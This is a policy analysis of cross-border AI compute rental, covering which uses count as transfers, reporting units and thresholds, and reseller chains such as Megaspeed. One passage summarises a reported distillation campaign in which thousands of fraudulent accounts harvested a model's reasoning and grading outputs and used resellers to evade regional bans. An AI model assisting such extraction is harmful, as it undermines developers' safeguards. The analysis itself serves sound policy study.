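A reasonable test of whether compute has changed hands is who decides which model it trains or runs. Someone who buys chips has that power, and the tenant in state H had it for 180 days. The test sensibly counts access to a managed training platform as a transfer, because the customer still picks the model. It also counts a service that runs weights the customer has uploaded, even if the provider sells this as API access.

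Fine-tuning through an API is harder to classify, because the customer supplies the data and starts the training. The European Commission (2025) suggested in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. This would work as a tie-breaker for compute too. A developer that keeps the weights can refuse requests or delete the modified copy. If the customer can download the weights, the arrangement should count as a tenancy.

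API customers can't use a prompt to make the chips train a different model, and the developer can read the prompt and refuse it. These limits restrict customers' control over what the chips run, even if a prompt is a kind of program.

The test works less well when a developer reserves many chips for one customer. Suppose an American developer sets aside 16,000 chips in state H to run its own model for a company from state T. The company cannot train anything on them. The test would exclude this contract, even though the company gets as much output as if it had rented the chips and run an equally good model. States concerned about such contracts could ask developers to report very large reservations as sales of AI services, listed separately from tenancies.

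### The case for counting only training

The main argument for counting training alone is that a trained model outlasts the tenancy, while inference leaves the tenant only outputs.

A rule on training would also cover few tenants, because frontier training needs thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Running models, by contrast, is ordinary business for banks, hospitals and online shops. A list of where each company runs its models, and on how many chips, could reveal how fast its services are growing.

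American policy took roughly this line for several years. The January 2024 proposal limited its reporting duty to customers training large models, and BIS's May 2025 policy statement also focused on training. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, BIS warned that foreign companies could be added to the Entity List for training models on behalf of Chinese companies if the models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

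The argument about lasting benefits is sound, but it assumes that operators and governments can separate training from everything else a developer does. The available figures suggest that this would be difficult.

### How developers divide their compute

Developers rarely disclose how they use their chips. The best figures come from press reports on OpenAI and Anthropic, and from documents that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

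| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference for customers | Final training runs as a share of R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half of its compute | About half | No estimate |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | About $2.7 billion | No estimate |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | No estimate | 22.6% |
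| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | No estimate | 12.3% |

The last column comes from Denain and Wu (2026), *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They define a final training run as one that produces a released model, including reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. The rest of R&D compute spending goes to experiments, synthetic data (training examples generated by a model) and unreleased models. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 accounted for about 7 per cent of its total compute spending.

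These percentages are rough because Denain and Wu had to estimate what each final run cost. Their estimate for one MiniMax video model ranges from $5 million to $51 million, and without that family of models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent. The percentages also measure spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of computation than of spending. But final runs would remain a minority of R&D even if the estimates were off by a factor of two.

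Training of all kinds may make up most of this compute, because many experiments are themselves small training runs. A rule that covered all training would reach much more of the compute than a rule for large runs. It would also require an operator to classify thousands of jobs, many of which last a few hours.

MiniMax rents all its R&D compute from cloud services. If its host states had counted only the final runs, they would have missed more than three quarters of what it spent on that compute, including the experiments that made the final runs possible.

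Inference now also takes up a large share of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, mostly rented. If half of them served customers, that is about 870,000, not far below ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute that Chinese developers rent abroad. The Anthropic figures imply a split of roughly 60 to 40 between R&D and inference. They are less certain because Epoch AI took them from near-final projections and estimated the inference cost from Anthropic's reported profit margin.

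### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning is the clearest problem for a rule that covers only training, because each cycle requires the model to generate many attempts, which is inference. The chips doing that work behave much like chips used to process customers' queries.

A developer could put the two parts of the cycle in different countries. Suppose it rents 12,000 chips in state H to generate attempts and uses 4,000 chips at home to adjust the weights. In many designs the machines in H need an updated copy of the weights only occasionally, so an ordinary long-distance connection may suffice. The developer could truthfully tell H that it was only running a model there. If H counted only training, it would report nothing, even though three quarters of the chips used to train the new model were on its territory.

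Synthetic data allows the same division of work. A tenant can generate a billion solved programming problems in Malaysia and train on them in Shenzhen. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projects that the leading developer will spend 20 per cent of its compute on such data in 2027, about the same share as on training runs. That is a guess about one company in one scenario, but synthetic data is already among the main uses of R&D compute in published figures.

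Large-scale inference can also matter without any training. A model with a trillion weights fits on about 25 H100s, so 16,000 H100s could run 640 copies, each working on many tasks at once. IAPS notes that the Senate's Remote Access Security Act gives training a frontier model, offensive cyber operations and surveillance campaigns as examples of dangerous remote access. A government could run the cyber operations or surveillance with a finished model it had downloaded for free.

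Inference can also partly replace training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* assumes that developers can get the same performance with less training if they use more compute to run the model, for instance by letting it work longer on each answer. If so, developers should devote comparable amounts of compute to training and inference. A rule that restricted or exposed only training would give them a reason to shift work towards inference.

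A bank's chatbot is still not worth reporting to foreign governments. A threshold based on how much compute a customer rents would exclude it without anyone checking what the chips were used for.

### Does distillation transfer compute?

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when competitors distill them.

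Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to American lawmakers earlier that month.

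According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which could serve as training examples. They also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria to provide scores for reinforcement learning. MiniMax's accounts concentrated on coding and software tool use, and moved nearly half of their traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

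Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. Its post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the developers it accuses and has long supported export controls. When the White House made a similar accusation against Moonshot in July, the Chinese embassy called it unfounded.

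Fortune (2026) noted that part of the dispute is about where acceptable practice ends. It also wrote that Anthropic had alleged violations of "corporate law", but in its post Anthropic complained of breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Such breaches can be serious, but they are not necessarily unlicensed exports.

The exchanges probably used little compute. Suppose each one produced 5,000 tokens (fragments of words) and the model used 100 billion of its weights for each token. At two operations per weight, 16 million exchanges would take about 1.6 × 10^22 operations, or roughly one six-thousandth of a run of 10^26. The 16,000 H100s in state H could do this in under three hours, even at 10 per cent of their peak speed. Anthropic publishes neither the size of its models nor the length of these exchanges, but even if the total were ten times higher, the chips would need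 only a little more than a day.

Distillation therefore transfers a model's abilities far more than compute. Claude's outputs were valuable because of the training Anthropic had already paid for, and the chips that produced them contributed little by comparison. Even a state's perfect declaration of its chips and tenancies would not reveal the exchange, and recording the exchange as a movement of computing power would be misleading.

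Adding API customers to a notification duty would not help much either. The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which is no more than a busy programmer might need. Their users got around Anthropic's existing ban on Chinese customers through services that resell access. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns from the pattern across many accounts, which the model's developer is in the best position to see.

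A developer still needs chips to train on the data it has collected, and Anthropic uses this to argue that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls. The argument is plausible for large models but hard to quantify, because nobody has published how much training the collected exchanges saved. Denain and Wu looked for indirect evidence in R&D spending. A company that learns from its competitors should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should make up a larger share of that spending. MiniMax fits this pattern and Z.ai does not, but a comparison of three companies is weak evidence. If MiniMax rented chips to train on collected exchanges, the tenancy would count as a transfer under the proposed test, whatever the source of the data.

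### Where existing rules draw the line

The November 2026 rule treats training and running a model alike, apart from its exception for recommender systems. Treating them alike avoids the problem of reinforcement learning split between two countries.

The rule goes further than the proposed test because it also "looks through the direct customer" (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Suppose a Singaporean developer rents 2,000 H100s to run a chatbot, and a tenth of its users work for Chinese companies. The operator has to judge whether the chips are providing compute "for" those companies and, if so, how many chips to count. Counting all 2,000 would put the total well above the threshold of about 758, but counting only a tenth of them would leave it well below.

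American controls on models are even less clear about API access. A June 2026 letter, examined by IAPS, required a licence to export Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter referred to sending or taking the model out of the United States, which leaves open whether answering a foreign user's request would count as an export. Anthropic shut off access to the service itself, so it apparently took the cautious reading. A treaty could avoid this confusion by stating whether it covers chips, weights or outputs.

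The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* cover which company is responsible for a model after somebody modifies it, not whether the access counts as a transfer. A modifier becomes the "provider", and takes on the legal duties of one, if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for the most capable class of models and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. The guidelines are not legally binding, but they will guide enforcement.

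The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same fine-tuning data requires more compute on a larger model. This threshold is fair to those who modify models, but it would be a poor way to decide which rentals to report. A tenant could use all 16,000 chips for 60 days to improve a model trained with 10^26 operations and stay just under one third of the original training compute. A tenant who started from a model trained with 10^23 operations would pass one third in about 90 minutes on the same chips. The operator would also need to know the original model's training compute, which developers often keep secret.

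The guidelines are more useful on what counts as training compute. For the most capable models, developers must include the inference that produced private synthetic data, even data they discarded. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. When a developer distills a stronger model, the compute used to train that stronger model does not count. For the exchanges that Anthropic described, the developer would count the estimated 10^22 or so operations that produced them, but not the compute Anthropic used to train Claude.

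But the guidelines also exclude exploratory research and failed experiments, because these improve the model only through what people learn from them. This makes sense for judging how capable one model is, but a state that wanted to know how much compute a foreign company had used on its territory would need to count that compute too.

An agreement on tenancies could therefore count the computing power available to the customer, as the November rule does, but only for customers that decide which model the chips train or run. The operator could still record the tenant's stated purpose. A tenant that later switched from serving users to training would have to correct that entry, but other states would already know about the chips.

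## In what units should rented compute be declared?

States should declare a large tenancy in two units. Before the customer gets access, they should report the capacity it has reserved. Afterwards, they should report how many hours it had each type of chip. Operators already have both figures because they need them to assign machines and send bills. The number of operations performed better indicates what kind of model a customer could have trained, but nobody knows it in advance and the operator can only estimate it later.

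### Capacity, time and work

Units of capacity describe how much computing power a customer can use at once. The simplest is the number of chips. H100-equivalents adjust that number for speed, and megawatts measure the electricity that the machines can draw. American export rules use total processing performance (TPP), for which National Law Review gives this formula:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

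A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each of those operations counts half as much, so the TPP stays the same.

Chip-hours add time. Ten chips for one hour and one chip for ten hours both come to ten chip-hours. Operations measure the work itself, which also depends on how well the customer's software uses the chips:

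operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips sustain. The earlier example, in which a company from state T rents 16,000 H100s in state H for 180 days, works out as follows:

| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate TPP | 16,000 × 15,832 | 253 million |
| Chip-hours | 16,000 × 180 × 24 | 69 million |
| Operations, at 16 bits and 40 per cent utilisation | 16,000 × 989.5 trillion × 0.4 × 15.55 million | 9.8 × 10^25 |

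The first two results follow from the contract and the chip's specifications. The third also needs a figure for utilisation. Forty per cent is realistic for a well-managed training run, since Meta reported 38 to 43 per cent when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s. The tenant would perform 7.4 × 10^25 operations at 30 per cent utilisation and 1.2 × 10^26 at 50 per cent. The same contract could therefore fall on either side of a 10^26 threshold, depending on the skill of the tenant's engineers. If they switched to 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, the count would double.

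### Existing thresholds on one scale

The next table converts the main legal thresholds into the same units, again assuming H100s, 16-bit numbers, 40 per cent utilisation and 180 days of continuous use.

| Threshold | H100s | Aggregate TPP | Chip-hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule | 758 | **12 million** | 3.3 million | 4.7 × 10^24 |
| EU AI Act | 1,625 | 26 million | 7.0 million | **10^25** |
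| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance | 1,700 | **26.9 million** | 7.3 million | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | 16,250 | 257 million | 70 million | **10^26** |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

The November threshold is low for frontier training. A customer with 758 H100s would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule covers amounts of computing power that can train or run advanced models. The threshold suits running such models much better than training them, because 758 H100s can hold about 30 copies of a trillion-weight model. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and expects it to affect more companies than the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance would have.

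That allowance was for shipments, so a customer could have bought 1,700 H100s a year without a licence and owned 5,100 after three years. The November threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese and other covered companies can use at any one time, so it does not rise each year.

The AI Diffusion Rule also had a higher threshold of 253 million TPP, almost exactly the total for the example's 16,000 H100s (253.3 million). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, buyers in certain transactions had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside a list of approved countries, including by renting them out. If the planned shipment exceeded the threshold, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first export.

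The 2023 order's provisional definition for foreign customers combined work with capacity. It required training to use more than 10^26 operations and to run on a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s at 16 bits. The tenant in state H could have trained for two years and passed 10^26 several times over without meeting the capacity condition.

The EU and the 2023 order count the operations used to train a single model, while the chip rules count hardware regardless of how it is used. In 180 days, the tenant in state H could train ten models with just under 10^25 operations each. None would reach the EU's threshold, although the tenant would have 21 times the computing power at which the November rule applies.

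### Four questions about each unit

Rented compute should be declared in a unit that the operator can measure without looking at the customer's data and, ideally, know before the work begins. Customers should not be able to keep the declared figure low by splitting their contracts, and the unit should still be meaningful when chips change or developers use lower precision.

| Unit | Can the operator measure it without seeing the customer's data? | Does the operator know it beforehand? | Can a customer keep it low by splitting contracts? | Does it work for new chips and lower precision? |
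|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Yes | Yes, if reserved | Yes | No |
| Aggregate TPP | Yes | Yes, if reserved | Yes | Mostly |
| H100-equivalents | Yes | Yes, if reserved | Yes | Only with an agreed conversion |
| Megawatts | Yes for a building, less easily for one tenant | Yes, if reserved | Yes | No |
| Chip-hours | Yes | Only if the contract fixes the hours | Yes, between operators | Only if listed by type of chip |
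| Operations | Only roughly | No | Yes, between operators | Only if the precision is stated |

A fixed number of chips becomes a weaker limit with every generation. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts clusters of more than 2,000 chips as usable for frontier training. Two thousand H100s have an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 32 million, while 2,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s have 108 million.

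Aggregate TPP handles this reasonably well, but it relies on the manufacturer's most favourable figure. National Law Review puts the B200 at 36,000 TPP and the B300 at 54,000. The difference comes from 4-bit arithmetic, since Nvidia's specifications give the two chips about the same speed at 8 and 16 bits. A customer training with 16-bit numbers would therefore get about the same speed from either chip, but would pass the November threshold with 223 B300s, compared with 334 B200s. This error is tolerable for a reporting duty because it leads to too many reports rather than too few.

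TPP also leaves out memory and the interconnects between chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but its larger, faster memory makes it better at running big models. A declaration could list interconnects separately, as the 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence does for chips.

Another advantage of TPP is that governments have already planned to use it for accounting. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, each country in a middle group would have had an allocation of TPP. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that chips approved under an ordinary licence would count against the host country's allocation. An operator with a special authorization would have had its own allocation, and its chips would no longer have counted against the country's. Two governments could use the same method to avoid counting a cluster twice.

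H100-equivalents are easier to picture, but they have no official definition. Analysts often count a B200 as 2.5 H100s, although the ratio of their TPPs is 2.3. A B300 counts as 3.4 H100s by TPP but about 2.3 by 16-bit speed, so two governments could honestly declare the same 10,000 B300s as 34,000 or 23,000 H100-equivalents. If declarations always list the model and number of chips, anyone can convert them later using any ratio they prefer.

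Megawatts are useful mainly as a check on the other figures, because outsiders can estimate them from power lines and cooling equipment. The industry also uses them in contracts. ChinaTalk reports that Megaspeed, the cloud company under investigation in Singapore, was at one point due to rent 68.4 megawatts in Malaysia. At roughly a kilowatt per H100, that would power about 68,000 H100s, or fewer B300s with more total computing power. A building's power supply also doesn't show whether it contains AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts in 2023, of which only a minority held AI chips.

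Operations are the closest unit to what governments want to know, but an operator needs utilisation data to calculate them. *Governing Through the Cloud* found that some providers already collect such data and others could with existing tools, but customers can distort it by changing their software, which would probably make it run slower. Without utilisation data, an operator can give only an upper bound by assuming that the chips always ran at full speed. For the tenancy in state H, this bound would be 2.5 × 10^26 operations at 16 bits and 4.9 × 10^26 at 8 bits, compared with a likely figure of 10^26.

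### Thresholds that researchers have proposed

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that cloud providers check the identity of any customer whose total operations passed a threshold. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the number of operations used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. Providers would calculate each customer's total from the chip-hours they bill, so they would not have to inspect anyone's code or data.

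GPT-4's training is usually estimated at about 2 × 10^25 operations. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, this would take 14 million H100-hours. Egan and Heim recommend warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold for customers whose needs are not known in advance. If the threshold were 14 million H100-hours, a customer using 16,000 H100s continuously without a fixed contract would trigger those warnings after about 18 and 29 days, and reach the threshold on day 37. If it had not passed the identity checks by then, the provider would cut off its access.

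They expected few such surprises. Customers who need thousands of chips must request them early and negotiate with sales staff, and most others would stay far below the threshold. This argument is convincing for a threshold of 14 million chip-hours, which would cost about $39 million at the August price of $2.80 per H100-hour. It is weaker at the November rule's level, because 758 H100s for a month cost only about $1.5 million. Many companies far from the frontier could spend that much, and their use may move back and forth across the threshold.

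Egan and Heim also point out that a developer's total use could be two to four times what its training run needs, because it tests and refines the model. If so, the 10^26 operations in state H might include a final run of only 2.5 to 5 × 10^25. *Governing Through the Cloud* treats the total as a "compute budget" that the customer can spend on one large model or many small ones. No single job at that provider can have used more than the total, even if the provider does not know what the jobs were. But the customer may have started training the same model somewhere else.

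More recent proposals tend not to specify a threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have cloud companies log all access under verified identities and refuse unverified users anything above a regulatory threshold. Providers would have to apply that threshold before granting access, which favours a unit of capacity over a count of operations.

Any threshold will also need regular review. Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a limit that covered only frontier models in 2023 may now miss some models that are just as capable. Egan and Heim add that society could raise the threshold if it becomes better able to deal with AI's risks.

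### Short bursts, spot machines and idle chips

A threshold based only on capacity treats a brief rental like a long one. Someone who rented 800 H100s for an hour would exceed 12 million TPP, although the rental would cost about $2,200 and the chips would perform only 10^21 operations. A customer renting 700 H100s would stay below 12 million TPP however long the rental lasted, yet over five years those chips could perform about 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the EU's threshold.

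Exempting all rentals shorter than a week would be a mistake, because 100,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in three days. A better exemption would depend on chip-hours. For example, states could exempt any rental that uses fewer chip-hours than the threshold amount of computing power would provide in a week, about 127,000 H100-hours. The one-hour customer would be exempt, while a customer with 100,000 chips would exceed that limit in little more than an hour.

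Detecting slow accumulation of compute requires a running total. A state could require a report once a customer had used 3.3 million H100-hours within a year, the amount 758 chips provide in 180 days. The customer with 700 chips would reach that total after 195 days. The operator could include other types of chip by multiplying each chip's hours by its TPP, which would make the limit about 52 billion TPP-hours.

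Spot capacity is harder to report in advance. Cloud providers sell spare machines cheaply on the condition that they can take them back at short notice, so neither side knows how many the customer will have next week. However, providers commonly limit how many machines an account may run at once. A provider could treat a limit above the threshold as a reservation, send a notice when it raises the limit, and report the actual chip-hours later.

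Customers sometimes reserve and pay for chips that they do not use. Suppose the tenant in state H runs jobs on only 6,000 of its 16,000 chips for the first two months. Declaring 16,000 chips would overstate its work, but the tenant could start using the other 10,000 overnight without asking anybody. Other states would want to know about that option, so the notice should give the full reservation. The later report could list reserved and active hours separately. Providers already monitor power use, and busy chips draw much more electricity than idle ones, so a tenant would struggle to make busy chips look idle.

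Another reason to count capacity from the moment the operator activates access is that some signed contracts never start. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled Tencent's five-year lease of 100,000 chips in early November, after American officials expressed concerns. If states had counted signed contracts, that lease would have added at least 1.6 billion TPP to the declared total, assuming chips at least as fast as an H100, even though it might never have provided any chip-hours.

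### Adding up several sites

A customer can stay below a capacity threshold by splitting its rented chips among operators. If it rents 500 H100s from each of four companies in four countries, each tenancy comes to 7.9 million TPP and needs no report, although the total is 32 million. The November rule combines the capacity of linked data centers, but four unconnected operators would probably not count as linked. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues on which companies should consider commenting to BIS.

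Splitting compute across sites makes it much harder to train a single large model, but it matters much less for running a finished model or generating synthetic data, because each site can do that work almost independently.

Banks face the same trick. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by making several smaller ones, a practice known as structuring. Congress made it a crime in 1986. For compute, Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about customers who buy from several of them. Competition law may restrict such sharing, but private set intersection could help by letting two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

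Governments could total each developer's rentals across providers themselves if they all used the same unit. *Governing Through the Cloud* considers standardized, combined reporting crucial to stopping developers from dividing their work among providers. Operators could report tenancies to their own government from a tenth of the threshold, or about 76 H100s, and governments could then add up the entries for each ultimate parent. This would create more paperwork, since an operator with 20,000 H100s could have up to 263 reportable tenants at once, compared with 26 at the full threshold.

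Capacity figures also need dates. Suppose the company from state T rents 16,000 chips in state H from January to June, then 16,000 in state J from July to December. If each state declared only its highest figure for the year, the company would appear to have 32,000 chips, although it never had more than 16,000 at once. Chip-hours don't have this problem, because adding the hours in H and J gives the correct total.

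The choice of minimum size can also change the estimated share of compute that is rented. ChinaTalk estimates that rentals made up about a fifth of all Chinese AI compute in November 2026. If it counts only clusters with more than 2,000 chips, the share rises to a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. A declaration that leaves out small clusters should therefore state its minimum size.

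### A notice before access and chip-hours afterwards

Reporting chip-hours alone would be simpler, but the information would often arrive too late. The tenant in state H could perform 10^25 operations in about 18 days, before the first monthly report was due. It could then download the model and leave. A notice of reserved capacity would reach other governments before the training began.

A notice alone would also be inadequate. It cannot show whether the tenant extended the contract, left early or bought spare capacity beyond its reservation, and it would miss customers who stay just below the threshold for years.

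In a mixed system, state H would give notice before day 1 that a company from T had reserved 16,000 H100s, or 253 million TPP, for 180 days. It would then report about 11.5 million chip-hours for each 30-day month. If the tenant left after 100 days, the reports would total 38 million chip-hours instead of 69 million. H would need to send a second notice only if the tenant's capacity rose substantially, for example by another 12 million TPP.

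The main drawback is that monthly figures can reveal how fast a company's business is growing. States could reduce this by reporting broad ranges or by sending the figures quarterly, since the initial notice already provides early warning. The work for operators should be modest, because American suppliers already have to include TPP in their monthly reports on certain chip shipments, and operators already calculate chip-hours for every bill.

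Governments would then estimate the number of operations themselves. They can combine the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours with their own assumptions about utilisation and precision, and revise the estimate if they learn more. If operators had to declare the number of operations, they would be certifying a figure they cannot measure well.

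## Can anyone see who is using the chips behind resellers and marketplaces?

Often nobody can see the whole chain of rentals. A company that rents out chips normally knows its own customer, but not whom that customer rents to. For a rental of thousands of chips, the companies involved usually hold enough records between them to identify the user, but somebody needs the authority to collect and compare those records.

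### What each company in the chain knows

Suppose an investment fund owns the 16,000 chips in state H, and the operator runs them for the fund. A Singapore reseller rents all of them for 180 days. It then rents 12,000 to the Singapore subsidiary of a company from state T, and the other 4,000 to small customers through an online marketplace. The subsidiary uses its chips to train a model for its parent.

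| Party | What it normally knows | What it may not know | What it could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund (chip owner) | The operator and the income from the chips | Who rents them | Serial numbers and the operator's name |
| Operator | The reseller, its payments and the machines it reserved | The reseller's customers | The size and dates of the tenancy, and how busy the chips are |
| Reseller | The subsidiary, its payments and its chip-hours | Whom the subsidiary is working for | Each customer's name, ultimate parent and chip-hours |
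| Subsidiary (sub-tenant) | Its parent and the purpose of the work | How the parent will use the model later | The end user and the purpose |
| Parent company (end user) | What it wants the model for | Perhaps where the chips are | All the compute its group rents |

The operator's only direct customer is a Singapore company. If state H asked only for the ultimate parent of each direct customer, the operator could answer truthfully without mentioning T. A reporting duty therefore has to reach the company that decides which model the chips train or run, which here is two contracts below the operator.

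Nvidia's sales records do not show who is using the chips either. Its accounts distinguish direct buyers, such as server builders, from the companies that end up using the equipment. Three direct buyers, which Nvidia does not name, provided about 36 per cent of its revenue in the quarter to 25 October, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026).

### Specialised clouds, brokers and marketplaces

Specialised GPU clouds, or neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips, unlike Amazon or Microsoft, which sell many other computing services. Some own their buildings, while others house their servers in other companies' buildings. They have grown quickly. Nvidia's data center sales to customers other than the largest cloud companies almost tripled in a year, from $16.1 billion to $47.5 billion a quarter. That figure also includes sales to industrial companies and other businesses, so the neoclouds' share is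 unknown.

Brokers bring together investors, data centers and customers, and may not own any chips themselves. Marketplaces pool machines from many owners and rent them out through one website. Some marketplaces take payment in cryptocurrency, and on these it can be hardest to tell who is using the chips.

The Wall Street Journal described this business in August 2024, in an article carried by Mint. Derek Aw, a former bitcoin miner, persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers with H100 chips. In June 2024 his company installed more than 300 of these servers in a data center in Brisbane. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 H100s, three times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. Three weeks after the installation, the servers were running AI software for a company in Beijing. Lawyers familiar with American sanctions told the newspaper that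 such deals broke no laws at the time.

On the platforms Aw used, buyers and sellers agreed terms in a "smart contract", an entry in a public digital ledger that identified them only by strings of letters and numbers. An outsider could in principle learn from the ledger that a large rental had taken place, but not who was behind it. Aw said that even he might not know who a buyer really was. Chinese companies also often bought through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere.

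This anonymity is probably less of a problem for frontier training than for inference and synthetic data generation, which pooled machines can handle. Marketplaces that pool scattered machines typically cannot train large models, so operators such as Aw were building larger clusters in single buildings, often for particular customers. An operator who designs a cluster around a customer's needs is likely to learn something about that customer. Aw's next project was a cluster of Blackwell chips for a Singapore company that he knew had a Chinese parent.

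A marketplace can also arrange access to a large cluster in one place. A former employee of a Shanghai start-up said his company turned to one after Amazon's cloud blocked it. The service found more than 400 servers with H100s in California, and the start-up trained its model on them. Under the November 2026 rule, the Brisbane rental would now need an American licence, but the Californian one would not, because the chips were in the United States.

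The big Chinese rentals that the press reported in 2026 mostly involved identifiable companies, such as Oracle, Datasection and the neoclouds that negotiated with Moonshot. It is unclear how much compute the cryptocurrency marketplaces handle now. One of them, io.net, had more than 40,000 chips in its network in 2024 and advertised that it did not check its customers. A marketplace like this should find it harder to buy new American chips, since suppliers now have to ask about a data center's customers, but it could still pool machines that other people already own.

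### Megaspeed's owners and customers

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that the United States and Singapore are investigating, has a simple ownership structure on paper. It began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Financial Express' *What is Megaspeed?* reports that The New York Times traced its origins to a Chinese gaming company. In November 2023 the shares passed to Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded the month before. Four days later, Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

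Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed's shares, and one person is the sole director of both companies. A reporter who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm there and no sign of Swiftdata, according to The Straits Times' *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. The design firm's co-founder said he had been there for more than four years and did not know Swiftdata or Megaspeed. An inspector who went to the registered address would have found no one from Swiftdata to question, though companies can have innocent reasons for registering at an address where they have no staff.

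Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. Bloomberg calculated that its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. The New York Times reported that Alibaba was among its customers. Reuters, in the article carried by Hindustan Times, found company filings showing that an Alibaba subsidiary had also provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. A check limited to ownership would have missed that connection because lenders are not shareholders.

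American officials are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and Singapore's police are investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether anyone re-exported chips that Speedmatrix imported. The ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix the permit needed to re-export them, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips. It told The New York Times that it complies with all applicable rules, including American export controls, according to Znews' *Người phụ nữ bí ẩn đang gây rắc rối cho Nvidia*.

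Nvidia has also defended Megaspeed. In 2025 a spokesman said the company was wholly owned and operated outside China and had no Chinese shareholders, and that Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion when it visited the company's sites. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of its chips that Nvidia had "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

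Even if Nvidia is right on every point, a chip count and a shareholder list show only that the chips are still in their racks and who owns the reseller. Megaspeed could pass both checks while renting most of its capacity to Alibaba. Such rentals were generally understood to be legal before November 2026, so having Chinese customers is weak evidence of smuggling.

### What an operator can check without reading customers' data

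Cloud companies generally promise not to look at their customers' code and data, and on some services they have no way to see them. *Governing Through the Cloud* examines what they can learn from records they already keep for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention. The table adds company registers, which anyone checking a customer would also use.

| Record | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
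| Payments | Who pays, and from which bank | An agent or subsidiary may pay for somebody else |
| Ownership registers | Shareholders and directors | They do not list a reseller's customers |
| Machines reserved and hours billed | The largest job the customer could have run | One large job and many small ones can look alike |
| Network traffic | Which machines work together, and how much data leaves the building | It may not identify the person at the other end |
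| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy | Power does not rise in exact proportion to the work done |

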